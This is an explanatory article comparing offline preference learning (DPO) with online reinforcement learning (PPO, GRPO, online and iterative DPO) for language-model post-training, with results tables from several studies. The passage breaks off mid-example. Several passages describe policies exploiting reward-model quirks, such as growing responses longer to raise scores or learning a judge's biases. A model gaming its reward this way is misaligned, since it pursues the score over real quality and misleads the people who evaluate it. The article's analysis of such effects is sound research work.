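# When on-policy data matters in language-model training: moving from offline preference learning to online reinforcement learning

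## What do offline, online and on-policy mean in language-model training?

In language-model training, on-policy data are responses that the model being trained has just written. Off-policy data are responses written by people, another model or an earlier version of the same model. The distinction applies mostly to post-training, when developers turn a network that has learned to predict text into an assistant that follows instructions or solves maths problems. Once developers have a way to tell good responses from bad, they can use offline preference learning, which trains the model on a fixed collection of compared responses. They can also use online reinforcement learning, in which the model writes new responses during training, and developers score these as they arrive and make the better ones more likely.

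Offline training is simpler and takes less compute, since a large model doesn't have to generate text throughout the run. Its best-known method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), appeared in May 2023 and started a debate that Lambert calls fierce in *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training. Part of that debate, about what a model's own responses add and when in training they begin to matter, is still open.

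### From example answers to a reward model

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Multiplying these along a response gives the probability of the whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation. A language model fits this definition if the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, so researchers call the model being trained "the policy". This is where the "policy" in "on-policy" comes from.

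Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect example responses and train the model to reproduce them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and built an SFT dataset of about 13,000 prompts for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. Writing good answers is slow, and people often find it easier to pick the better of two, so developers next collect preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to one prompt with the better one marked. For InstructGPT, labellers ranked model outputs for 33,000 prompts.

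To turn comparisons into scores, most work relies on the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of contests. It supposes that every response has a hidden score $r$, and that the chance of a judge preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The chance is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% with a one-point lead and 88% with a two-point lead. This assumption is convenient but not true. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) uses it for most of the paper, but grants that it is unreasonable for judgments pooled from many raters, and collecting judgments at scale requires pooling.

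A reward model is a network that estimates these scores. Developers typically take the SFT model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and train it to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. With $y_w$ for the winner of a pair and $y_l$ for the loser, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_R=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's weights. The result is a stand-in. Behind it is a trusted judge, the source of the judgments that the reward model approximates: human labellers for InstructGPT, and often a stronger model in experiments where human labels would cost too much.

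### The objective

Given a score, training the policy looks like a matter of making the score as high as possible. In practice developers subtract a penalty for moving away from where the policy started:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, usually of the SFT model. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the natural logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. It is zero when the models agree and grows as they differ more. It is measured in nats, and $\beta$ sets the penalty per nat.

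*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, gives two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only for responses like those it was trained on, and without some constraint the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Past a certain point, the reward model's score keeps rising while quality as rated by the trusted judge falls, which researchers call over-optimization.

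### The online route

Online reinforcement learning optimizes this objective in a loop. The policy generates one or more responses to each prompt in a batch, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make better responses more probable. The adjusted policy then generates responses to the next batch. Reinforcement learning is used because text consists of discrete tokens, so one cannot simply differentiate the score with respect to the weights.

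For years, the standard algorithm was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). The penalty is usually subtracted from the score, so the reward for a response is $r_\phi(x,y)-\beta\big(\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. Another network, the critic, estimates how much reward to expect from a half-finished response. The advantage is the difference between the actual reward and the critic's estimate. PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens with a negative one. To limit each step, PPO tracks the ratio between a token's current probability and its probability when the policy generated it. Once that ratio has moved far enough from 1 in the direction that improves the objective, moving it further brings no more improvement.

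This clipping lets developers make several updates on one batch of responses. By the last update, the responses come from a slightly outdated policy, so even PPO, which is generally classed as on-policy, tolerates a little off-policy data. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers usually make at most several updates before generating new responses.

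The critic is expensive, since it is often as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek on training models for mathematics, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops it. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each with its siblings:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

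If one of four answers to a maths problem is right (score 1) and three are wrong (score 0), the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right answer then gets an advantage of about +1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. If the answers are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. The rest of the update resembles PPO's, except that the KL penalty is usually part of the loss rather than the score. DeepSeek sampled 64 responses per question and made a single update before sampling again. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method saves memory by keeping two full sets of model weights instead of three.

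### The offline route

DPO optimizes the same objective without the reinforcement-learning loop. Its short derivation explains why people regard the two as competing methods for the same job.

Start from the objective and ask which policy would maximise it for a given reward function, if one could choose any probability distribution at all. The answer is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

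The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the response's reward, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. If we call the right-hand side $q$, a few lines of algebra, which Lambert writes out for beginners, turn the objective into $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q)$. The first term does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is largest when $\pi=q$.

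As a recipe this is useless, because computing $Z(x)$ means summing over every response the model could possibly give. But one can solve the same equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Now recall that the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the awkward term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both and cancels. What remains is a formula for the probability of a preference that contains two policies and no reward model. Put the trainable policy in the place of $\pi^*$, ask that it make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, and the result is the DPO loss:

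$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

This is the reward model's loss, except that the score is now computed from the policy and the reference policy as $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\big(\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, the reference model gives each a probability of one half, the better one scores a point more than the other, and $\beta$ is 1. The best policy then gives them probabilities of 73% and 27%. Halving $\beta$ weakens the penalty for drifting from the reference, and the probabilities become 88% and 12%. When $\beta$ is 1, the difference in reward can be recovered from the probabilities alone, since the natural logarithm of 0.73/0.27 is about 1, so the policy and its reference already contain everything that the reward model would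 have supplied.

Each training update pushes the winner's probability up and the loser's down, and the push is stronger the more wrongly the policy currently orders the pair. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. Even with it, the loss depends only on the margin between winner and loser, so, as Lambert points out, the loss can fall while the winner's probability also falls, if the loser's falls faster.

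The model does not have to generate any responses during this training. In the original outline, the reference model generates the pairs and humans label them. Rafailov and colleagues expected people to reuse public datasets, however, and for that case they suggested first fitting the reference model to the winning responses, which brings it closer to the unknown model that wrote them. This does not ensure that the dataset represents the responses the policy will come to give, a property that later work calls coverage.

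### DPO with fresh pairs

The DPO loss compares pairs of responses and is the same whatever their source. Online DPO takes the pairs from the current policy. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a version by Guo and colleagues in which the model writes two responses at each training step, a second language model picks the better one, and the model is trained on the pair with the ordinary DPO loss. Swamy and colleagues instead draw 25 responses per prompt, rank them with a reward model, and pair the highest-ranked with the lowest-ranked. For maths problems, Lanchantin and colleagues pair a random correct answer with a random incorrect one, and skip the prompt if the answers are all correct or all incorrect.

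Training can also fall between offline and online. In iterative DPO, developers train a model on a whole dataset, use the resulting model to generate a new dataset, and repeat. Lanchantin and colleagues describe the range with a number, $s$, which counts the weight updates between refreshes of the generating model. Training is fully online at $s=1$ and offline at $s=\infty$, where the model generates its responses only once, before training starts. They call everything in between semi-online, and they tried values of 5, 10 and 100.

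PPO and DPO differ in many ways, so comparing them shows little about the effect of the data. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study, used the same loss (a close relative of DPO's), hyperparameters and prompts in both arms and varied only the source of the responses. "Online" and "offline" in that study therefore refer only to where the responses came from.

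### Who wrote the responses, when, and who judged them

Papers don't use these terms consistently. *Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), uses on-policy and off-policy only to describe whose responses the model learns from. It treats this separately from the older reinforcement-learning question of whether the dataset is fixed or still growing. By its definition, a response from an earlier version of the policy is off-policy, which would make semi-online DPO at $s=100$ off-policy for nearly all of its updates. In *DeepSeekMath*, "offline" means that the SFT model generated the responses before training began. The offline arm in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments is of this kind too. Such a run trains on responses from the policy's initial version, whereas a run on a public dataset trains on responses from other sources. Papers call both "offline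 DPO", so a reader comparing results has to check which one the experimenters ran.

It is safer to ask separately who wrote the responses, when they did so, and who judged them and when.

Authorship and timing usually go together, but they need not. *DeepSeekMath* describes a case where only the timing changes. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, developers let a model answer questions, discard the wrong answers and train on the rest. They can collect the answers from the SFT model beforehand or from the current policy as it changes, and the training step is identical. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) saved every response from an online reinforcement learning run, then used plain supervised training to teach the same starting model from those responses. It included right and wrong answers alike and made one update per batch, in the order in which the first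 run had produced them. On four benchmarks, the new model closely tracked the original run's learning curve. The second run was off-policy because the new model had written none of the responses, and offline because the dataset was complete before training began. Yet each batch came from a policy at a comparable stage of learning. The models were small (1.7 and 4 billion parameters) and the method requires an online run first, but the result shows that which model wrote a response and the stage of learning at which it was written are different variables.

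The age of the judgments is the easiest thing to overlook. A reward model scores fresh responses throughout an online run, but the human judgments behind its scores may be months old. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) uses fresh judgments as well. It trains Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to write plans for alignment experiments, with a second instance of the same model as the reward model. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 stands in for the human expert, and the reward model receives its written comments during training. For an upper bound, the paper also trains Haiku directly on the expert's scores, which it notes would be too expensive in practice.

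Five common set-ups differ as follows.

| Set-up | Who writes the responses | When | Who or what judges them, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on a public dataset | Other models or people | Before training | People or a strong model, before training |
| Iterative DPO | The policy as it stood after the last round | Between rounds | Usually a reward model or an answer check, between rounds |
| PPO against a frozen reward model | The current policy, give or take a few updates | Throughout training | The reward model, throughout; the people it imitates, before training |
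| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | The current policy | Throughout training | A mechanical check, such as a matching answer or a passed test, throughout |
| Reinforcement learning with continuing human judgments | The current policy | Throughout training | The trusted judge, throughout, either directly or by way of a reward model that developers keep updating |

Real projects don't fit neatly into one row. InstructGPT belongs much nearer the middle than the bottom, because most of its comparisons came from the supervised models and only some from PPO policies. Ouyang and colleagues write that one can repeat the reward-modelling and PPO steps indefinitely, each time collecting new comparisons on the best policy so far. Repeating them this way would put InstructGPT in the bottom row.

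### Why the comparison is a puzzle

Outside language models, the advantage of online learning is unsurprising. A program that learns a game by playing it gets the true result of every new move it tries, which a program studying old records cannot get. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is similar because a checker tests whether each new answer is correct.

In classic reinforcement learning from human feedback, as Tang and colleagues stress, the reward model learns from the same preference pairs that DPO would use to train the policy directly. InstructGPT's PPO stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels. New prompts carry some information about what users ask for, but the online stage's only information about which answers people prefer comes from the old comparisons, through the reward model.

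Swamy and colleagues make the objection precise using the data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory which implies that processing a dataset cannot add information about its source. Training a reward model on the preference pairs can therefore lose information about human preferences but cannot add any, and sampling from the policy cannot add any either. The usual defence of interactive learning is that the learner sees its own mistakes and practises recovering from them. This does not obviously apply to a language model, because it ordinarily cannot take back a bad token.

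They also prove that, in an idealised setting, fitting a reward model and optimising a policy against it gives the same policy as fitting the policy directly to the preference pairs. This holds if the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same set of reward functions, both trainings find their true optimum, and there is no reference model. With a reference model, and if the policy class also contains the ideal solutions, the online route gives the DPO solution. Neither result depends on the number of pairs or on how well they cover the possible responses.

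The theorem's assumptions are strong but not absurd, since developers commonly build the reward model from the same network as the policy, and often from the same checkpoint. Swamy and colleagues designed an experiment to match those assumptions as closely as they could. They trained models from the open Pythia family to summarise online posts. The policy and reward model started from the same SFT checkpoint and learned from the same set of preference pairs. The offline and online arms both used the DPO loss, with the same hyperparameters and number of gradient steps, and differed only in their training responses. Under the theorem, the two arms should have performed equally well, but online DPO did clearly better. A round of online DPO also improved a model that had already finished offline DPO, without any new human judgments.

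## How much do models gain from training on their own fresh responses?

In an experiment by Swamy and colleagues on one narrow task, summarisation, online DPO beat offline DPO although both learned from the same human judgments. Lanchantin and colleagues compared offline and online training on a general-purpose assistant. Training on fresh responses improved the model roughly twice as much as offline training in mathematics and more than twice as much in chat. Results from other experiments vary widely, from needing a tenth as many judgments to no gain at all, partly because offline and online runs usually differ in more than the age of the responses.

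### Mathematics and chat

The Meta runs all started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open instruction-following model with 8 billion parameters. For mathematics, the group took problems from NuminaMath, a public collection, and removed proofs, multiple-choice questions and synthetic problems, which left about 261,000. A program checked the model's final answer against the known one and treated equivalent forms, such as 2/4 and 1/2, as the same. For chat, the group used 1,000 opening messages that users had sent to ChatGPT. Chat has no answer key, so an existing reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored the responses.

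The DPO runs all used the same loss. They ranged from offline to fully online depending on $s$, the number of updates between refreshes of the generating model. A fully online GRPO run provided a comparison with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The maths results below are percentages of correct answers over 50 attempts at each problem.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath test problems | AMC23 |
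|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

On Math500, offline DPO added 6.3 points and online DPO added 11.3. The pattern is similar on the other two tests, though the standard errors on AMC23, four to seven points, are too large to rank the methods. All the error margins come from repeated sampling of the finished model, so they don't measure how much a second training run would have differed.

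The online and semi-online DPO runs refreshed the reference model along with the generating model, while the offline run kept the original reference, so the runs differed in more than the freshness of their data. Since the KL penalty pulls the policy towards its reference, refreshing the reference lets the policy move further from its starting point. The group refreshed it because online DPO on maths was prone to collapse into very short answers when the reference was fixed. Part of the maths gap could therefore come from the looser penalty. Comparison with the GRPO run doesn't rule this out, because that run kept the original reference but used a penalty coefficient a hundred times smaller.

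The chat runs are better evidence on this point because every DPO arm kept the original reference model and used the same penalty, and the gap was still there. The group measured it on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, with two OpenAI models as judges. AlpacaEval reports a length-controlled win rate, meaning how often a judge prefers the model's responses to a baseline's, corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers. Arena-Hard makes a similar comparison on different prompts.

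| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=10$ | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=5$ | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

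(The paper's own table appears to have two of these column headings switched. The arrangement here follows the form of the error margins and a later table in the paper that repeats some of the numbers.)

Online DPO scored far higher than offline DPO on AlpacaEval, by 30 points with GPT-4-1106 as the judge and by 23 points with GPT-4o. Offline training raised the win rate by 26 points with GPT-4-1106, nearly half the gain from online training, but by only 7 points with GPT-4o, about a quarter of the gain.

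These win rates show that online training made the small model very good at writing what a judge like GPT-4o prefers, which is much narrower than making it a better assistant. The paper also scores Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model from the same family with almost nine times as many parameters. GPT-4o gives it 43.5 on AlpacaEval, well below the small model's 62.8 after online DPO. But the large model scores 67.2 on Math500, while the small model's score fell from 47.4 to 35.0 during its chat training. This loss was avoidable, since mixing maths and chat prompts in one online run brought the small model to 57.3 on Math500 and 65.6 on AlpacaEval.

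The results also call for caution because the group tested one starting model at one size, and no people judged the responses. It chose the best checkpoint of each chat run with Athene-RM-8B, the same reward model used in training. An online run has more chances than an offline one to exploit that model's quirks, and selecting checkpoints with the same model won't reveal this. Responses grew longer during the online and semi-online chat runs because the reward model scores longer responses higher. The group adjusted for length when it chose checkpoints, but conceded that some exploitation of the reward model may remain. The final scores, however, came from other models.

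### How fresh is fresh enough?

The semi-online rows are perhaps the most surprising. In the maths run with $s=100$ and 64 problems per batch, the generating model could fall up to 6,400 problems behind the policy, but this made no measurable difference. In chat, refreshing the generating model every 5 or 10 updates gave most of the benefit of refreshing it after every update, and $s=10$ beat $s=5$ on AlpacaEval, so there is no sign that performance declines steadily as the responses age.

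However, the group found $s=100$ too unstable for chat with its settings. With only 1,000 prompts in batches of 32, the policy goes through the whole set in about 32 updates, so at $s=100$ it makes about three passes before the generating model is updated. A full chat run of 1,500 updates makes about 48 passes, and at the end of it an offline policy is still learning from responses generated by the initial model.

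The choice of algorithm mattered less than the source of the responses. GRPO and online DPO finished within a point of each other on all three maths tests. In chat they were up to eight points apart, and GRPO was ahead on one of the four measures. Adding the GRPO loss to the DPO loss made no substantial difference, and neither did pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one instead of drawing a single pair. Increasing GRPO's group size from 4 to 8 responses raised the Math500 score from 55.7 to 58.1, but 12 responses did no better than 8.

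The entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, a measure of how varied its choices are, fell sharply in every online and semi-online maths run. The accuracy figures don't show this drawback, and a bonus for higher entropy didn't reliably prevent it. The offline run showed no such fall, but its entropy was measured on the starting model's responses, so the measurements would have missed a fall.

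### What new judgments add

The chat experiments used fresh responses but kept the reward model fixed. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind measured the effect of using fresh judgments as well. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 prompts, with one choice between two responses for each. To simulate the human rater, they used a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback.

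The paper calls one arm "offline" that most papers would call online reinforcement learning with a frozen reward model. In this arm, the SFT model writes every pair of responses that the simulated rater judges. A reward model learns from the rater's choices and then stays fixed while the policy trains against it on the policy's own fresh responses. Both arms train the policy on fresh responses, and they differ mainly in the judgments used to train the reward model. In the online arm, the current policy writes the pairs that the rater judges, and both the reward model and the policy take a small step after every batch of 64 choices.

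With the same number of choices, the online arm reached a clearly higher win rate against the SFT model than the offline arm did. An intermediate arm also beat the offline arm. It collected new choices every 400 batches, then retrained the reward model and the policy from their starting points on all the data gathered so far. According to the group, shorter intervals increase the advantage of this approach but require training more models.

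The paper's headline result is that a further refinement, called information-directed exploration, needed fewer than 20,000 rater choices to match what the offline arm achieved with 200,000. The policy writes 16 responses to each prompt. A hundred small networks attached to the reward model each predict the rater's choice for every pair, and the rater sees the pair on which the predictions vary most. This avoids wasting choices on pairs that say the same thing. If the prompt asks whether a comment is positive or negative, for example, choosing between "positive" and "Neutral" is more informative than choosing between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

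That is a saving of more than ten times, though online training shouldn't get all the credit. It is also unclear how much active selection would help other methods. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares active with random selection in online DPO and finds that random selection is hard to beat. The abstract of *Efficient Exploration at Scale* also projects a thousandfold saving at a million choices. This projection comes from fitting a two-parameter curve to results that stop at 200,000 choices, and the offline run used for comparison would need a billion.

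The arms also differ in ways unrelated to when the judgments were made. The online arm trains on the best and worst of its 16 responses as well as on random pairs, while the offline arm uses only random pairs. The group developed each method by trial and error, which is a sensible way to find good recipes but doesn't isolate a cause. The simulated rater both supplies the training choices and computes the final win rate, so a policy that has learned its particular biases will score well. The win rate also isn't corrected for length.

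Asghari and colleagues also had to deal with a practical problem. Earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then collapsed. One could go back to a checkpoint from before the collapse or lower the learning rate to postpone it, but both cost performance. The remedy was a small change to the training signal. For a response $y$ paired with $y'$, the update raises or lowers the log-probability of $y$ in proportion to

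$$p(y\succ y'\mid x)-\tfrac12+\epsilon$$

where $p$ is the reward model's estimate of the chance that the rater prefers $y$. Without $\epsilon$, a response with a 70% chance of winning gets a push of +0.2 and its partner gets −0.2, so the two cancel. If $\epsilon$ is 0.01, the pushes become +0.21 and −0.19. The group calls this an affirmative nudge and shows that it prevents the collapse. The paper doesn't explain why the runs collapsed in the first place. The remedy suggests that pushing responses down as hard as up had something to do with it, perhaps in the way that DPO can lower the probability of a winning response along with that of the loser, but this is a guess.

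New judgments seem to help more when a reward model learns from them. The online DPO method that Guo and colleagues proposed in 2024 has no reward model and updates the policy directly on a judge model's choices. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* explains that it uses a judge model because human labels at every step would cost too much. Asghari and colleagues also tested methods without a reward model. The best of these did somewhat better than the offline arm but much worse than the online arm that had a reward model. A likely reason is that a direct update uses each judgment once, on the two responses compared, whereas a reward model can apply what it has learned to any number of further responses from the policy.

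### Where the gain is small or absent

In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) tested whether the responses have to be the model's own. They used EuroLLM-9B, a European multilingual model, and 20,000 prompts in each of seven languages. The model generated 64 responses to each prompt, and an off-the-shelf reward model scored them. They then trained EuroLLM-9B with DPO, pairing the highest-scoring response to each prompt with one about two standard deviations below the average score. For comparison, they ran an otherwise identical procedure with responses from aya-3B, a smaller model. Both datasets were complete before training began, so the experiment isolates the source of the responses and doesn't test online training.

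According to the abstract, the gains require on-policy data, but the results are less decisive. When the researchers trained EuroLLM-9B on all seven languages together, its own responses raised its average score on 32 benchmark datasets by about 0.4 points, and by 1.2 points in the best language. Responses borrowed from aya-3B raised it by about 0.2 points on average and 1.7 in the best language. EuroLLM-9B's own responses gave a larger gain, 3.6 points, in a run on Italian alone, but there are only three Italian datasets and the Italian scores vary widely between set-ups. Also, aya-3B scored lower than EuroLLM-9B in all seven languages before any of this training, so its responses were probably worse as well as borrowed, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

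Zhang and colleagues then tried online DPO, for Danish only and with 16 responses per prompt instead of 64. Offline DPO had gained about 0.6 points by step 200, while online DPO never moved more than 0.2 points from where it started. The researchers suggest that an online policy exploits the biases of an outside reward model, since it keeps training on that model's scores for its own changing responses. They call the result only suggestive, which seems right because Meta's online chat runs also relied on an outside reward model and did very well.

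The kind of test probably explains much of the difference. The European datasets measure skills such as reading comprehension, general knowledge and grammar, and training with a reward model that scores answer quality does little to improve those. When the researchers had a judge model compare open-ended responses instead, the multilingual DPO model, which was trained offline, beat the model it started from in all seven languages, with length-controlled win rates between 53.8% and 58.4%. The same DPO model had gained less than half a point on the knowledge tests.

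*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) uses a weak language model to label preference pairs for a stronger one. The paper tests this method offline and online on Qwen2.5-3B, with the same weak model as judge in both cases. It concludes that the method is highly effective offline but may do less well online unless developers keep updating the reward model as the policy changes.

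Small gains were also reported before 2025, when much of the evidence came from comparisons of PPO with DPO. Xu, Fu and colleagues, in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), found that PPO outperformed DPO. Ivison and colleagues, in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), found that PPO's advantage was up to 2.5 points in mathematics. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (2024) summarises PPO's advantage in this line of work as about 1% averaged across benchmarks, and about 10% when PPO has a "gold" reward model, which stands in for the true judgments.

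These comparisons provide little evidence about the effect of fresh responses alone, because the losses differ and the result also depends on the quality of PPO's reward model. Guo and colleagues' method replaces old responses and old judgments together, so a gain could come from either. Tang and colleagues' single-loss comparison avoided both problems.

### When the environment responds

Unlike in chat, where nothing happens after the response, a model that operates software has to deal with the consequences of its actions. Old data can fail in a more basic way in this setting.

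The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026), from the phone maker vivo, describes a model that carries out tasks on Android phones by reading the screen and choosing where to tap or swipe. The researchers started two training runs from the same SFT model, using the same reinforcement learning algorithm, a version of GRPO. One run used trajectories (records of the screens and actions in an attempt at a task) collected in advance. In the other, the model acted on live devices and received the screen that resulted from each action.

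| Training | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 74.9 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning on recorded trajectories | 73.9 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning on live devices | 82.0 |

Training on the recorded trajectories produced no improvement. The one-point drop is probably noise, though the report gives no error margins. The researchers attribute the result to recordings containing only the screens that followed the recorded actions. Once the policy favors a different tap, the recording has no data on where that tap would have led, and training can only make the actions already in the dataset more or less likely. On a live device, the model is exposed to the results of its own mistakes and can learn to recover from them. It can also find routes to the goal that no one had recorded.

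This benefit differs from the one in the chat experiments. Each live attempt provides new facts about how apps behave that the old recordings don't contain, so the puzzle about where the extra information comes from doesn't arise here.

The evidence is a single comparison on vivo's own benchmark, where automatic judges decided whether the model completed each task. The report nevertheless calls online interaction a precondition for reinforcement learning on long tasks of this kind. *OffSeeker* (2026), a project on research agents, argues the opposite and uses offline DPO to avoid the cost of online training. An SFT model attempts each task several times. *OffSeeker* then pairs each of the two highest-scoring attempts with each of the two lowest-scoring ones, which gives four pairs per task and about 21,000 in all. This dataset is fixed before DPO begins, but it records the model's own attempts.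 Vivo's offline run never executed the model's own choices, so it shows little about how well a model would learn from its own saved attempts.

### What else changes between the arms

The comparisons above differ in what they hold fixed, which makes it risky to line up their gains side by side.

| Comparison | Prompts | Source of the scores | What else differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanchantin and colleagues, chat | Same set in both arms | The same frozen reward model | Nothing in the DPO loss, reference model or penalty |
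| Lanchantin and colleagues, maths | Same set in both arms | The same answer check | The online arm refreshes its reference model |
| Asghari and colleagues | Same pool, but the online arm takes an extra step on prompts without new choices | Reward models that learn from equal numbers of choices, on older or newer responses | Selection of pairs, the affirmative nudge |
| Zhang and colleagues, own or borrowed responses | Same set in both arms | The same frozen reward model | The ability of the model that wrote the responses |
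| *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* | Not described separately for the two arms | Automatic judgments of each attempt | Whether a device executes the model's actions |

Gains from extra prompts are easy to mistake for gains from fresh responses. PPO can use prompts that have no human labels, whereas DPO on human comparisons can use only the prompts in the dataset. In the Google DeepMind study, after each batch of judged prompts, the online policy gets a second batch on which only the reward model ranks the responses. The Meta study used the same prompts in every arm.

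The quality of the scores can matter about as much as the freshness of the responses. In a separate test, vivo's researchers changed how the automatic judge decides whether an attempt has succeeded. The judge had given one overall verdict, but now it checked each attempt five times against a list of specific conditions, all of which had to hold. Online training with this procedure reached 77.4% on the harder version of the benchmark, up from 72.5%, although the definition of success had not changed. This gain of 4.9 points is not far below the 7.1 points that live devices had added over SFT on the easier version. Poor results from an online run can therefore come from a noisy judge rather than from online training itself.

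Compute is harder to control for. The Meta paper reports no comparison at equal compute, so we don't know whether an offline run could narrow the gap by using the same amount on more candidate responses or better-chosen pairs. In the Danish experiment, the imbalance favored the offline arm, which chose from 64 responses per prompt while the online arm chose from 16. Response length can bias any score based on preferences. The AlpacaEval results and the multilingual win rates correct for it, but the Google DeepMind win rates do not.

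It also matters whether the online arm received new judgments. In mathematics, the answer check supplies them with little effort, so the online arm's advantage there combines fresh responses with fresh, reliable judgments. In the Meta chat runs, no one collected new judgments, but the gap of 23 to 30 points on AlpacaEval may still partly reflect how much each arm learned from the reward model, Athene-RM-8B. Athene was trained on preference data that neither arm saw directly. The offline policy received information from that data only through Athene's scores for the starting model's responses, while the online policy also received scores for thousands of newer responses. The summarisation experiment by Swamy and colleagues doesn't have this problem, because its reward model had no extra preference data.

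## Why does it help to sample from the current model?

Training may make a model more likely to give responses that nobody has compared, and sampling from the current model reveals them. Sampling also lets developers train against a reward model, and learning to score responses seems to take less data than learning to write them. Experiments support both explanations, but neither accounts for every result. The order of the data also matters. When Tang and colleagues saved the data from online runs and shuffled them, new models trained on the shuffled data usually did much worse than the originals.

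### What a fixed set of comparisons leaves open

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The dataset compares only A with B, and judges mostly prefer A. The two policies below fit those comparisons equally well.

| | A | B | C | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Nearby policy | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Distant policy | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 1.77 |

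Both policies make A four times as likely as B. The reference model makes A 1.25 times as likely, so both policies have raised the ratio by a factor of 3.2. The DPO loss depends only on this factor, so it is the same for both policies. If $\beta$ is 1, both correspond to a 76% chance that a judge prefers A to B. But the distant policy answers C 90% of the time, and nobody has compared C with anything.

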